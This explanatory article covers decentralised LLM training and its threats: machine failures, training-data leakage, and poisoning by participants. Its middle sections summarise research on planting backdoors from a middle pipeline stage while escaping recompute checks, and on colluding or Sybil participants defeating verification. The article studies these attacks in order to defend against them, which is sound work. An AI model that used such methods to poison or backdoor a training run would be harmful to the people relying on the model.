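# Threats to decentralised training of large language models: hardware failures, data leakage and poisoning

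## What do machines send each other when they train a language model together?

Decentralised training means training one machine-learning model on computers that belong to different owners and communicate over ordinary internet connections. Companies normally train a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, in a data centre where thousands of identical chips share a purpose-built network. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, for example, on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. *Agora*, a report on a system for training over the internet, notes that few organisations can build or rent a cluster like that (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). Decentralised training instead uses machines that volunteers, universities and small companies already own or rent by the hour. The initiator starts a run and usually supplies the training text. Each machine that joins, or each group of machines under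 one owner, is a participant.

Training a language model on machines pooled by strangers carries three risks. Machines drop out or miscalculate. A participant may work out private training text from the numbers it receives. It may also send false numbers, either to spoil the model or to plant a hidden behaviour in it. Engineers had worked on machine failures for years, but Lu, Dai and colleagues argued in *Position* (2024) that nobody had systematically studied data theft or false numbers in this setting. All three risks depend on which numbers leave a machine, who receives them and how often.

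### One training step

A language model is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines it with its own stored numbers, called weights or parameters, and passes a new list to the next layer. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the last layer predicts the next token.

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model runs some text through its layers and predicts each next token. A formula compares these predictions with the real tokens and gives a single number, the loss, which is high when the predictions are bad. The backward pass then works from the loss towards the first layer and computes the weight gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if a given weight changed slightly, for every weight. Finally, the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

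This example uses a model with two weights to show the numbers involved. Machine 1 holds the weight 3, machine 2 holds the weight 0.5, and each multiplies its input by its weight. The model's input is 2, the right answer (the target) is 4, and the loss is half the squared error.

Machine 1 computes 2 × 3 = 6 and sends the 6 to machine 2. An intermediate result like this is called an activation. Machine 2 computes 6 × 0.5 = 3. The target is 4, so the loss is ½ × (3 − 4)² = 0.5.

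For the backward pass, machine 2 starts from the error, 3 − 4 = −1. With this loss formula, the error is also the rate at which the loss changes with the output. Machine 2 multiplies the error by the activation to get its own weight gradient, −1 × 6 = −6. It also multiplies the error by its weight to get the activation gradient, −1 × 0.5 = −0.5, which is the rate at which the loss changes with the activation. It sends the activation gradient back to machine 1, which multiplies it by its input to get its own weight gradient, −0.5 × 2 = −1.

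Both weight gradients are negative, so raising the weights lowers the loss. If each machine subtracts its gradient times a learning rate of 0.01, the weights become 3.01 and 0.56, the output rises to 3.37 and the loss falls to about 0.20. The machines exchanged only two numbers, 6 and −0.5, and machine 1 never received the target, nor machine 2 the input.

### Cutting the model into stages

The toy model is a small example of pipeline parallelism, in which each participant holds one stage, a block of consecutive layers. For every passage of text, each stage sends activations to the next stage, which sends activation gradients back. Participants do not send each other their weights or weight gradients.

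Real activations are large because a stage outputs a list of numbers for every token. In the 8.6-billion-parameter model that Avraham and colleagues trained, each token has 5,120 numbers and each passage has 4,096 tokens, so the activations for one passage take up about 671 megabits. A home connection of 200 megabits per second needs more than three seconds to send them from one stage to the next, and a gradient of the same size has to come back. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin calculates that one forward pass through a similar model with 32 layers takes about three minutes over a slower link.

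The method is still practical for two reasons. First, computation grows faster than traffic as models get bigger. Doubling the length of each token's list doubles what a stage sends but roughly quadruples what it computes. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues named this the square-cube law in *SWARM Parallelism* (2023). Second, activations can be compressed. Avraham and colleagues built their model so that every activation lies in a small subspace that all stages share, so a stage needs to send only about 51 numbers per token. The receiving machine can rebuild the full activation exactly, so the compression doesn't hide anything from it.

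The machines at the two ends of a pipeline receive more information than those in the middle. The first stage takes in the text itself, and the last needs the correct next tokens, which are the same text shifted by one place, to compute the loss. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that honest machines run both ends, and Lu and colleagues make the same assumption. Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, operated both ends itself in its 2026 run, but says this was because they needed stable, fast hardware.

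### Copying the model

In data parallelism, every participant holds the whole model, trains its copy on different text, and sends out only the weight gradient. Suppose participants A and B both hold the weights 3 and 0.5. A gets the gradients −1 and −6 from the example above. B's example has input 1 and target 1, which gives an output of 1.5, an error of 0.5, and gradients of 0.25 and 1.5. Both participants update their weights with the averaged gradients, −0.375 and −2.25, so their copies stay identical. A central server can do the averaging, or the participants can do it themselves in an all-reduce, where each machine averages one slice of the gradients and sends the result to the others.

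In the basic version, the machines make this exchange at every step, and it contains one number for every weight in the model. For a model with billions of weights, that is tens of gigabytes. Avraham and colleagues estimate that one exchange takes tens of minutes over a home connection, compared with less than a second for a whole step in a data centre.

The usual remedy is to exchange less often. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) has each participant take hundreds of steps alone, then send only the total change in its weights, called a pseudo-gradient. If participant A takes two steps alone at a learning rate of 0.01, its weights go from 3 and 0.5 to 3.01 and 0.56, and then to about 3.017 and 0.598. The pseudo-gradient is the starting weights minus the final ones, or about −0.017 and −0.098. It has the same signs as an ordinary gradient, so a second update rule can use the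 average of everyone's pseudo-gradients like an ordinary gradient to update the shared model. Participants then start the next round from the updated model.

Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with eight participants, 500 local steps per exchange and a model of 150 million parameters. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means it predicts unseen text better), against 15.30 for eight machines that used the same amount of computation but exchanged gradients at every step. Lengthening the interval from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. However, their largest model had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes the loss of quality at longer intervals to drift, meaning that the longer the copies train apart, the less their average resembles the update that constant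 exchange would have produced.

The large runs of this family have used shorter intervals. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 run (2024) synchronised after every 100 steps, with about 38 minutes of computing followed by about 8 minutes of synchronisation. The run described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) synchronised after every 30 steps. This took only 70 seconds after 20 minutes of computing, because participants compressed their pseudo-gradients more than 146-fold. Each participant sent the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. It kept the remainder and added part of it to the next round. Each participant uploaded its pseudo-gradient to cloud storage that everyone in the run could read, and everyone downloaded the ones that went into the average.

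### How this differs from federated learning

DiLoCo builds on federated learning, an older method for training on data that must stay on its owners' devices, such as phones. Each device holds the full model, trains it on its own data and shares only the weight updates. A central server may combine the updates, or the devices may combine them among themselves, as *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes.

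Data-parallel runs over the internet exchange the same kind of information as federated learning, but the training data usually come from a different source. In federated learning, each device keeps its own records private, whereas the organisers of the Covenant-72B run assigned public web text to the participants. Leakage matters more when an initiator wants help training on private documents, because the participants doing the computing are then the ones who might extract them.

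Pipelines differ more from federated learning, which was Lu and colleagues' main point. A federated server collects updates once per round and can compare them directly because every device computed the same kind of update for the same weights. A single pipeline exchanges values at every boundary between stages, and those values vary with the text much more than gradients do. Lu and colleagues describe decentralised training as primarily a matter of pipelines. This is only partly true, because INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both gave every participant a full copy of the model.

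### Combining the two

Full copies restrict who can join, since every participant needs enough memory for the entire model. In the Covenant-72B run, each needed eight Nvidia B200 chips. Cruz's *Orion-100B*, an account of a rival system by the company Macrocosmos, gives their combined rental price as about $50 an hour. A pipeline can use much smaller machines, but unlike a run with full copies, it stops as soon as one stage disappears.

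SWARM, a design proposed by Ryabinin and colleagues, assigns each stage to a group of participants that all hold the same layers. Programs called trainers, which hold no weights, send each piece of text through the stages, picking one member of each group along the way. Faster machines get more work. If a machine doesn't respond, the trainer sends the piece to another member of the group and stops using the failed machine for a few minutes. Periodically, the members of a group average their weight gradients and update their weights. A participant therefore sends and receives activations and activation gradients on the path between stages, and weight gradients within its own group.

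Agora follows this plan with some changes. Members of a group never exchange gradients. Instead, they average 5% of their weights every 20 steps, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps. Outside contributors send their weights to machines that Pluralis runs, and only those machines compute the averages. In the 8.6-billion-parameter run, activations also passed through trainers, so contributors never sent them directly to one another. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes peer-to-peer routing for the next run. Orion-100B also uses local steps, with the three copies of each stage training independently for about ten steps before merging their weights.

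### Who has done it, and who could join

The figures below for INTELLECT-1, Consilience (a run by the company Nous Research on its Psyche network) and Covenant-72B come from a comparison by Lidin and colleagues. The figures for the other runs come from their organisers.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Design | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Full copies, 100 local steps | Approved participants |
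| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Full copies, compressed exchange every step | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Full copies, 30 local steps | Open |
| Pluralis-8B (May–June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 7 stages with several copies each | Open, with screening |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 16 stages with 3 copies each | 48 rented GPUs, not open |
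| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | Stages with several copies each | Community contributors |

Training runs described as "open" admit participants in different ways. Covenant-72B had at least 70 participants, whom nobody vetted, but a validator scored their updates and admitted at most 20 to each round's average. Pluralis set requirements for memory, bandwidth and delay, checked that each newcomer ran unmodified software, and let in no more than 60 contributors at a time. Of the 612 clients that asked to join, 208 got in. Contributors could hold only the five middle stages. Approval does not necessarily mean that the organisers know who a contributor is. The acknowledgements of the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) list companies such as Hugging Face alongside contributors identified only by online handles.

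Decentralised training has produced working models. Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. Lidin and colleagues caution that differences in data and training recipe make this a loose comparison. The scale is still modest. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts INTELLECT-1, Consilience and an 8-billion-parameter Pluralis model at about a thousandth of the computation used in more centralised training. Orion-100B has a large parameter count, but its training stopped after about two days because of cost, and Cruz presents it as a test of the system.

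Volunteer projects have started smaller. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* (2026) has about 658 million parameters, and the project released it with random weights so that volunteers could train it from scratch.

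## How do an attacker's aims and powers sort the threats into classes?

In the earlier example, machine 1 should multiply 2 by 3 and send the activation 6 to machine 2. If machine 1 loses power, machine 2 receives nothing and the step stops. If machine 1 skips the multiplication and sends 0, the model's output is 0 and the loss rises from 0.5 to 8. The error is −4, so machine 2's weight gradient is −4 × 0 = 0 and that machine learns nothing from the step. If machine 1 sends −6, the output is −3 and the loss is 24.5. Even if machine 2 sends only correct numbers, it can do harm by keeping a copy of every activation and trying to work out the text from them later.

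The same wrong number can come from a broken chip, a participant who wants to be paid without doing the computation, or a saboteur. Security researchers therefore start from a threat model, which states what kind of attacker they assume. For decentralised training, it has to cover the attacker's aim, what the attacker knows beforehand (such as the code or the starting weights), which values reach its machines and which values it can change. It also has to state what share of participants the attacker controls, whether several attackers work together (collusion), and which parties everyone trusts. A defence can fail if these assumptions are wrong. For example, taking the majority's answer among eight copies of a stage works against three attackers but fails against five.

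Attackers also differ in whether they interfere with the training. A passive attacker, also called an honest-but-curious participant, does its share of the work correctly but studies the information it receives. Checking its output won't expose it, because the output is correct, so defences have to limit the information it receives or what it can infer from that information. An active attacker sends false information or withholds information it should send, which leaves a trace in the run that others may or may not notice.

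### Three attackers, then two

Lu, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, sorted threats into three classes by the attacker's power. The weakest attacker can only cause hardware failures, and sees neither the training data nor the values that travel between stages. A stronger attacker can read those values and steal the data, which is a privacy inference attack. The strongest can change the values, which is a poisoning attack.

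The version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024 has only two types of attacker, one who reads data and one who alters it. Lu and colleagues moved hardware failures to a separate discussion of how a training system maintains its speed, which also covers what to do after detecting an attack.

The change makes sense for repair, because the system has to find a replacement machine or restart the step whatever made the original machine stop responding. It has to do much the same after removing a dishonest participant.

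But the new version does not cover a participant who disconnects on purpose. *DICE* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a design for training with paid strangers, counts failure to respond among the things a malicious participant may do. Dolatabadi and colleagues list denial of service, which includes dropping essential updates and flooding the system with useless ones. Motive matters because a saboteur can pick the worst moment to disconnect. In Agora, if a machine left while averaging its slice of the weights, every other copy of the stage would have to use its own values for that slice. Avraham and colleagues therefore let only Pluralis' own machines compute the averages. They were worried about unreliable contributors, but this also protects against hostile ones.

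The preprint also reverses the usual definitions of targeted and untargeted poisoning. Researchers normally call poisoning untargeted when it makes the model worse in general, and targeted when it plants a behaviour of the attacker's choosing, known as a backdoor. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) uses the words this way, for example. The reversal looks like a drafting error, because the preprint then uses "untargeted" in the normal sense for its own experiments, which stop models from learning. The ICML version corrects it.

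### Where the ranking breaks down

Attackers can be ranked by power if each one can do everything the weaker ones can. This is true of the first two attackers, because any participant that can read activations can also switch its machine off. Failures need no attacker, but some don't belong at the bottom of the ranking. A chip with a hidden fault can return a wrong result without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Such a chip changes the values in the run, as the strongest attacker does, but without any aim.

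The case for ranking altering above reading is weaker still, because an attacker can alter the training without reading any activations. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attacker who contributes a small set of samples to the training data but has no access to the training program, the loss formula or the model's weights. The samples change what the model learns so that the attacker can later extract private records that other people supplied. Lu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that whoever provides the data is completely trustworthy. That is reasonable if a hospital trains on its own files, but much less so if the text comes from many contributors.

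An attacker may also be able to read messages without being able to alter them. In DICE, participants sign their messages digitally, which lets the receiver check that nobody changed a message on the way but doesn't hide its contents. Someone listening on an unencrypted connection could therefore read every message but couldn't change one undetected. Conversely, in federated learning with a central server, a device can send a false update while seeing only the combined result of everyone else's updates.

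A middle stage of a pipeline has both powers, because its job is to receive activations and send on its own output. An attacker who steals data therefore differs from one who sabotages training mainly in what they want and how much risk they will take. Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025) make this point in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, where they criticise the earlier work, which all three co-wrote. They object that it lets the attacker control any stage, and that the initiator would very probably notice the tampering. Their own attacker changes nothing, because it also aims to stay hidden.

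Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that a crude attack is easy to detect because the loss jumps, but that the jump does not necessarily identify the attacker. In a single pipeline with no copies, a stage has nothing to compare its input with. The initiator would know that something was wrong but would still have to search for the stage responsible.

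A less powerful attacker can do more harm than a more powerful one. The initiator can usually recover from sabotage by restoring a saved copy of the model, but it cannot take back medical records that a passive participant has already reconstructed.

### Participants who want to be paid

Dolatabadi and colleagues sort malicious participants by aim: disrupting the training, free-riding, planting backdoors, extracting private data, and exaggerating their contribution to gain credit or reputation. They note that one attacker may do several of these at once. Lu and colleagues' scheme has no category for free-riding or exaggerated contributions.

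A free-rider wants the reward, or access to the finished model, without doing the computing. It sends false values, as the strongest attacker does, but it doesn't want to spoil the model and has good reason to avoid damage that would expose it. Lin and colleagues assume that all participants are selfish and rational, and they treat copying another participant's update as a form of fraud that may hardly affect the model. Their system makes validators, who check other participants' work, publish a short digital fingerprint of their results before anyone reveals the results, so a lazy validator has nothing to copy in time.

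Whether cheating is profitable depends on the reward rule. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) compares two rules in a test with 30 devices and an image model of about 44,000 weights. Five of the devices cheated. Two sent zeros, two sent random noise, and one sent its update from five rounds earlier. One rule paid in proportion to a quality score, so zeros earned nothing and noise earned almost nothing. The other rule used zero-knowledge proofs (a cryptographic way to prove a fact without revealing the data behind it) to check only whether the score passed a fixed threshold, and paid everyone above it the same. Late in the training, random noise regularly passed the threshold and earned as much as honest work. Because the model is tiny and the cheats are crude, the test is weak evidence of how often cheating would succeed in a language-model run. It does show that paying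 everyone above a threshold the same gives participants an incentive to do just enough to pass.

The Covenant-72B run used a finer test. The organisers assigned each participant its own portion of the text, and a validator measured how much each submitted update lowered the loss on a sample of that portion and on a sample of other text. Training on a passage normally lowers the loss most on that passage, so an update that lowered it more on the other text had probably come from elsewhere, and its sender got a negative score. Lidin and colleagues present this as a way to discourage copying.

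There is little evidence that such scoring resists participants who set out to cheat. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier run that used the same scoring mechanism, Gauntlet, to train a model of 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds with open participation. Each round averaged the updates of the 15 best-scoring participants, but the validators could compare only five participants per round, so many updates were probably included because of their senders' earlier record. The accompanying simulation had one participant that processed more data, one that had fallen out of step with the shared model, and one ordinary participant. The scores ranked them sensibly, but none of them was trying to cheat.

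Rewards can also create new aims. In an earlier contest on Bittensor, the blockchain network that also hosted Covenant-72B, participants each trained a whole model and the winner took all the rewards. According to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), this encouraged them to hoard their models, and the successor system pays each machine in proportion to its work.

An attacker may aim to steal the model itself. Covenant-72B's organisers released its weights to everyone, which leaves nothing to steal, but Pluralis wants to keep its weights private. Avraham and colleagues argue that open participation can pay for itself only if the finished model stays within the network that trained it, so in Agora no participant ever holds all the weights. A group that collected one copy of each stage would have the whole model, even if it computed every value correctly. Lu and colleagues'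 passive attacker steals text, not weights, so their scheme has no class for this theft either.

The financial incentive to cheat currently varies between systems. Covenant-72B rewarded its participants through a blockchain, so cheating had a financial payoff. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) describes attacks on decentralised reinforcement learning, where participants share model-written answers that earn scores. These attacks had no paying system to target when the paper appeared, since it mentions a few test deployments but no active system that paid participants.

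### What four papers assume

The table compares the attackers in the ICML version of Lu and colleagues' work and in three later papers on pipelines. Dai and colleagues try to reconstruct private text, Dolatabadi and colleagues try to detect tampering, and Ersoy and colleagues try to plant a backdoor.

| | Lu and colleagues | Dai and colleagues | Dolatabadi and colleagues | Ersoy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
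| Aim | Stop the model from learning | Reconstruct private text unnoticed | Disrupt the training | Plant a hidden behaviour and leave the rest intact |
| Active or passive | Active | Passive | Active | Active |
| Position | One stage, which can vary | One middle stage | Any stage except the first and last | One middle stage |
| Knowledge | The whole framework and most training details | Its own layers and the values that pass through them | Varies; in one test, the detection method | The starting model and how the layers are divided |
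| Share controlled | One stage at a time | One stage | Under half the copies of every stage | One stage |
| Collusion | None | None | None at first, allowed in later tests | None |
| Trusted parties | First and last stages, central server | All other stages | First and last stages, checkers between stages | All other stages |

All four put the attacker in the middle of the pipeline. Lu and colleagues and Dolatabadi and colleagues trust the end stages because those stages handle the text. Ersoy and colleagues exclude the end stages because an attacker there could tamper with the text directly, which other researchers have already studied. They chose the middle, where an attack is harder, to show that a backdoor is possible even there. Securing the middle therefore doesn't show that a run is safe when strangers hold the end stages.

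The table doesn't show one difference in method. Lu and colleagues' attacker falsifies the message, so its output doesn't match its weights. Ersoy and colleagues' attacker gradually changes its own weights and then computes honestly with them, so a checker who recomputed the stage's output using the current weights would find nothing wrong.

### Which assumptions survive open participation

The assumptions about the attacker's knowledge are the most realistic. Anyone can read Agora's code, and the Covenant-72B team published intermediate versions of its model, so an attacker would normally know most of the training details. Ersoy and colleagues argue that decentralised fine-tuning has to start from an open model, because the alternatives are to expose a private model or to use encryption that is still far too slow for training. Their attacker also needs to know exactly which layers it will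 hold, but it could prepare a version of the attack for each possible stage.

Dai and colleagues' attacker seems to know very little, but it needs a public copy of the starting model. Fine-tuning changes a model's activations only moderately, so the attacker can use the public copy in place of the private model. This matches the situation of a company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents. The attacker has no such copy at the start of a run that begins with random weights, as Covenant-72B's did.

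If anyone may join, it is reasonable to assume that an attacker can control a single stage, because one person can register under many names. This is called a Sybil attack, and Lin and colleagues include it in their threat model. Hardware requirements make it more expensive. At the rental price given earlier, running eleven Covenant-72B participants, a majority of the 20 places in a round's average, would cost about $550 an hour. But this expense only deters attackers who have to do the work, so the deterrent depends on how well the scoring detects fake contributions.

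Dolatabadi and colleagues allow many attackers, as long as they make up less than half the copies of each stage. In most of their experiments 25% or 37.5% of the copies at each stage are malicious. They defend these figures as normal for the field, where the papers they list test between about 19% and 47%, and say that they want to deter attackers and don't expect so many in practice. Limiting the total number of attackers isn't enough, however, because they also have to be spread out. The paper gives a formula for this. If the system assigns machines to p stages at random, with d copies of each stage, then every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε as long as the number of attackers, b, satisfies

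b ≤ dp/2 − p√((d/2) · ln(p/ε)).

With 100 copies of each of 16 stages and ε = 0.05, the formula allows 528 attackers among 1,600 machines, or 33%. With 8 copies of each of 16 stages, as in the paper's main experiments, the formula's right-hand side is negative for any ε below about 0.29, so it gives no useful guarantee.

The formula is cautious, so failing it doesn't prove that there is a problem, but a direct calculation does. If 32 attackers land at random among 128 places, there is an over 80% chance that they make up at least half of one or more groups of eight. The experiments avoided this by placing the same number of attackers at each stage. Small groups are therefore the weak point. Open runs also don't assign machines at random. Agora sends newcomers to whichever stage is short of machines, which an attacker might exploit by withdrawing its own machines from a stage and rejoining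 under new names.

When anyone can join the training, the hardest assumption to justify is that attackers do not collude. Lu and colleagues' defence gives each stage a copy of the previous stage's layers, so that it can repeat and check that stage's work. They state that it catches every attack, and their reasoning holds for a single attacker. Two neighbours who work together could defeat it, because the first can send false activations while the second, which should check them, reports nothing and computes correctly from the false values. Later stages would then find that everything matched. Dolatabadi and colleagues did test coordinated attackers and found that their method held up until more than about 60% of the attackers acted together.

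Dolatabadi and colleagues use SWARM's trainers, which already relay the activations, as the trusted machines that run their checkers. They estimate that a trainer costs about $0.15 an hour to rent in the cloud, compared with $1.21 for a machine that holds a stage of a 4-billion-parameter model, so the initiator could afford to run all the trainers itself. If volunteers ran the trainers, the system would need a way to authenticate them, which the paper leaves to future work. The plan also depends on routing everything through trainers, so the peer-to-peer routing planned for Agora's next run would remove the place where the checkers run.

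The method also needs a starting period with only honest machines, to learn what normal activations look like, but this is easy to arrange. In the paper's example, the initiator starts a 40-stage model on 40 of its own machines and then admits 280 public ones. It still owns one machine in eight, including a reliable copy of every stage.

Nobody can see inside a contributor's machine. Agora's software makes a machine leave the run when it detects its own faults, such as invalid values in its gradients or two failures in its last three rounds of averaging. This works when the participant is honest and the machine has bad hardware or a poor connection. A hostile participant could remove the rule, so the protection depends on the check that newcomers run unmodified software.

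All four papers in the table also treat the initiator as the possible victim. Lin and colleagues argue that a rational initiator has nothing to gain from cheating, since it wants a good model and needs people to keep helping. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* instead assumes that the people who set the training tasks may also break the rules, or collude with some workers to increase their gains.

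## What happens when a machine fails in the middle of training?

In the two-machine example, machine 1 sends the activation 6 and waits for the activation gradient −0.5. If the gradient doesn't arrive, machine 2 may have crashed, slowed down or lost its connection. Machine 1 cannot distinguish these cases, so it can only wait until a timer runs out.

The repair depends on the cause. A crash wipes the machine's memory, so a replacement has to get the weights from somewhere else. A slow machine still has its weights and only needs more time or less work. A machine that loses its connection also keeps its weights, but they may be out of date when it reconnects. With silent data corruption, the machine sends its result on time, but the result is wrong and training continues with it.

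### How often machines fail

Lu and colleagues cite Meta's 2022 OPT run, which needed over a hundred restarts. *FailBench* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) reports that the later Llama 3 405B run had more than 400 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Most came from the GPUs (the chips that do the computing) and their memory.

In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them caused by hardware. The job still spent 95–97% of its time training, but they estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes.

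*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports incidents from 778,135 training jobs over three months. Most incidents produced an error message, which the monitoring software typically picked up within about a minute. But 9.9% were hangs, in which a job stopped making progress without any message, and one hang took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose. In another 17.3%, engineers had stopped the job to change the code or the data, rather than because of a failure.

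Failures are harder to measure in runs over the internet because participants also leave by choice. Covenant-72B had far more participants over the whole run than places in any one round, which implies considerable turnover, but Lidin and colleagues give no figure for how much of it came from failures.

### Why one lost stage stops a pipeline

If machine 2 disappears, no other machine holds the weight 0.5. Machine 1 can still multiply inputs by 3, but it has nowhere to send the results and receives no gradient to learn from. In a longer pipeline, all the other stages would be idle too.

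Data parallelism handles failures better. If participants A and B each hold the full model and B drops out, the update uses A's gradients alone (−1 and −6) instead of the average of both participants' gradients (−0.375 and −2.25). The update is noisier because it is based on less text, but A can still use it.

Data-parallel training can continue after a machine fails only if the others can finish exchanging gradients without it. In an all-reduce, every machine's result is incomplete without the missing machine's slice. Aljbab and Barrak tested the effect of a failure on eight GPUs by abruptly killing one process. An eight-stage pipeline halted, as did the data-parallel set-ups that waited for every machine. The remaining processes detected the failure only after about 600 seconds, the software's default time limit. One data-parallel set-up kept going because its central server averaged whatever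 gradients arrived within five seconds. It lost about 14% of its speed, close to the missing worker's one-seventh share.

A shorter time limit lets the remaining machines detect a failure sooner. When Aljbab and Barrak set the limit to 30 seconds, detection took 30 seconds. Over home connections, however, one exchange of activations can take several seconds, so a very short limit would expel participants that are only slow.

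### How often to save

The simplest protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the other values the update rule needs. After a failure, the machines load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then. More frequent checkpoints leave less work to repeat, but saving them takes more time.

The best interval balances the two. Let *s* be the time one save takes, *T* the training time between saves, and *M* the mean time between failures anywhere in the run. Saving adds *s*/*T* to the training time. A failure strikes on average halfway through an interval and costs *T*/2 of work, which adds *T*/(2*M*). The total is

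overhead ≈ *s*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*).

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

*T* = √(2*sM*).

The overhead is then √(2*s*/*M*). Engineers call this the Young–Daly rule.

Suppose six machines each fail once every 60 hours on average, and saving a checkpoint takes 3 minutes, or 0.05 hours. One of them then fails every 10 hours on average, so the best interval between saves is √(2 × 0.05 × 10) = 1 hour. Saving takes 5% of the time, and repeating lost work takes another 5%.

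With a hundred such machines, a failure comes every 36 minutes and the overhead rises to about 41%. At that failure rate the approximation is rough, because it ignores failures that happen during a save or while the machines are repeating lost work. If failures arrive randomly at a steady average rate, the expected time to finish one interval and its save is *M*(e^((*T*+*s*)/*M*) − 1). The last column below uses this formula with the same intervals.

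| Machines | Time between failures | Time between saves | Overhead, simple rule | Overhead, fuller formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 hours | 1 hour | 10% | 11% |
| 24 | 2.5 hours | 30 minutes | 20% | 23% |
| 100 | 36 minutes | 15 minutes | 41% | 56% |

Neither formula includes the time spent restarting, which can be the larger loss. In Meta's test with about 98,000 GPUs, restarting everything took up to 10 minutes. If each restart took the full 10 minutes and a failure occurred every 18 minutes, 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, would go to training.

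In a data centre, faster saves reduce the training lost when a machine fails. Wan and colleagues store backup copies on other machines in the cluster, which lets them save after every step with less than 0.9% overhead. They also keep tested spare machines ready, and they remove a whole group of suspect machines when finding the faulty one would take too long. Their three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time training.

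Home connections make such copies much slower. A stage with a billion weights typically needs three 4-byte numbers per weight (the weight itself and two running averages), which total 12 gigabytes. Uploading them at 200 megabits per second takes 8 minutes. The participant could save to its own disk instead, but then the copy is out of reach if the participant leaves. This matters less in a data centre, where the hardware stays in place. According to *Leto* (2026), engineers resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs by restarting on the same machines, and the share was 73% in a separate study of a 256-GPU cluster.

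### Reshaping the job and keeping spare layers

If no replacement is available, the remaining machines can divide the model differently. In the toy example, machine 1 would load the weight 0.5 from the checkpoint and do both multiplications itself. Varuna, a 2022 system, reorganises jobs this way, which Lu and colleagues call job morphing. The run still has to stop while the machines load their new layers, and it then continues more slowly.

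Bamboo (2023) avoids most of that pause by giving each machine a redundant copy of a neighbour's layers. When a machine disappears, the neighbour that holds a copy of its layers takes over. This redundancy uses extra memory and computation even when nothing fails. Oobleck (2023) works out in advance how to split the model among different numbers of machines. After a failure, it switches to a layout that fits the remaining machines, which get any missing layers from another copy of the pipeline. This saves planning time during recovery, but it needs at least one surviving copy of every layer.

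Lu and colleagues object that all three systems either add delay at restart or use extra computing power, which defeats the purpose of pooling cheap machines. Aljbab and Barrak found that regularly copying training state into another machine's memory slowed training by between 3.7% and 176%, depending on how they divided the model. They did not run Bamboo or Oobleck. For ordinary data-parallel training, the slowdown was 3.8%, compared with 0.5% for saving to disk. Restoring from memory was faster than restoring from disk by a fraction of a second, which hardly matters when reconnecting the machines takes seconds.

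Redundancy is worthwhile when failures are very frequent. *SPARe* (2026) combines redundant computation with checkpoints, and reports a 40–50% improvement in total training time over checkpoints alone and plain replication, using figures meant to represent a cluster of 600,000 GPUs. Training runs over the internet use far fewer machines, but each machine may be much less reliable.

### Rerouting around a missing participant

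SWARM reroutes a failed machine's work to another participant in the same stage, so training continues as long as every stage has at least one working participant. A new participant copies the current weights from those that remain.

Suppose each machine is offline 10% of the time, independently of the others. A pipeline with 16 stages and one machine per stage would have every stage online only 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 19% of the time. With three machines per stage, all three machines in a given stage are offline 0.1% of the time, and the pipeline has at least one machine online in every stage about 98% of the time. Real failures are less independent, since a power cut or an outage at one cloud provider can take several machines offline together.

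Even when every stage still has machines, uneven losses slow a run down, because the stage with the least computing power limits all the others. SWARM therefore moves machines from stages with little waiting work to the stage with the longest queue. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this using the number of machines online during 32 hours of a real run on cloud computers that the provider could take back at any time. Without rebalancing, the pipeline reached 82.7% of the best possible speed overall, but only 45.4% in the last hour, because the imbalance had built up. Moving machines every five minutes raised these figures to 95.8% and 88.9%. Rebalancing worked less well with more stages, since chance then affects each stage more.

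### Letting participants come and go

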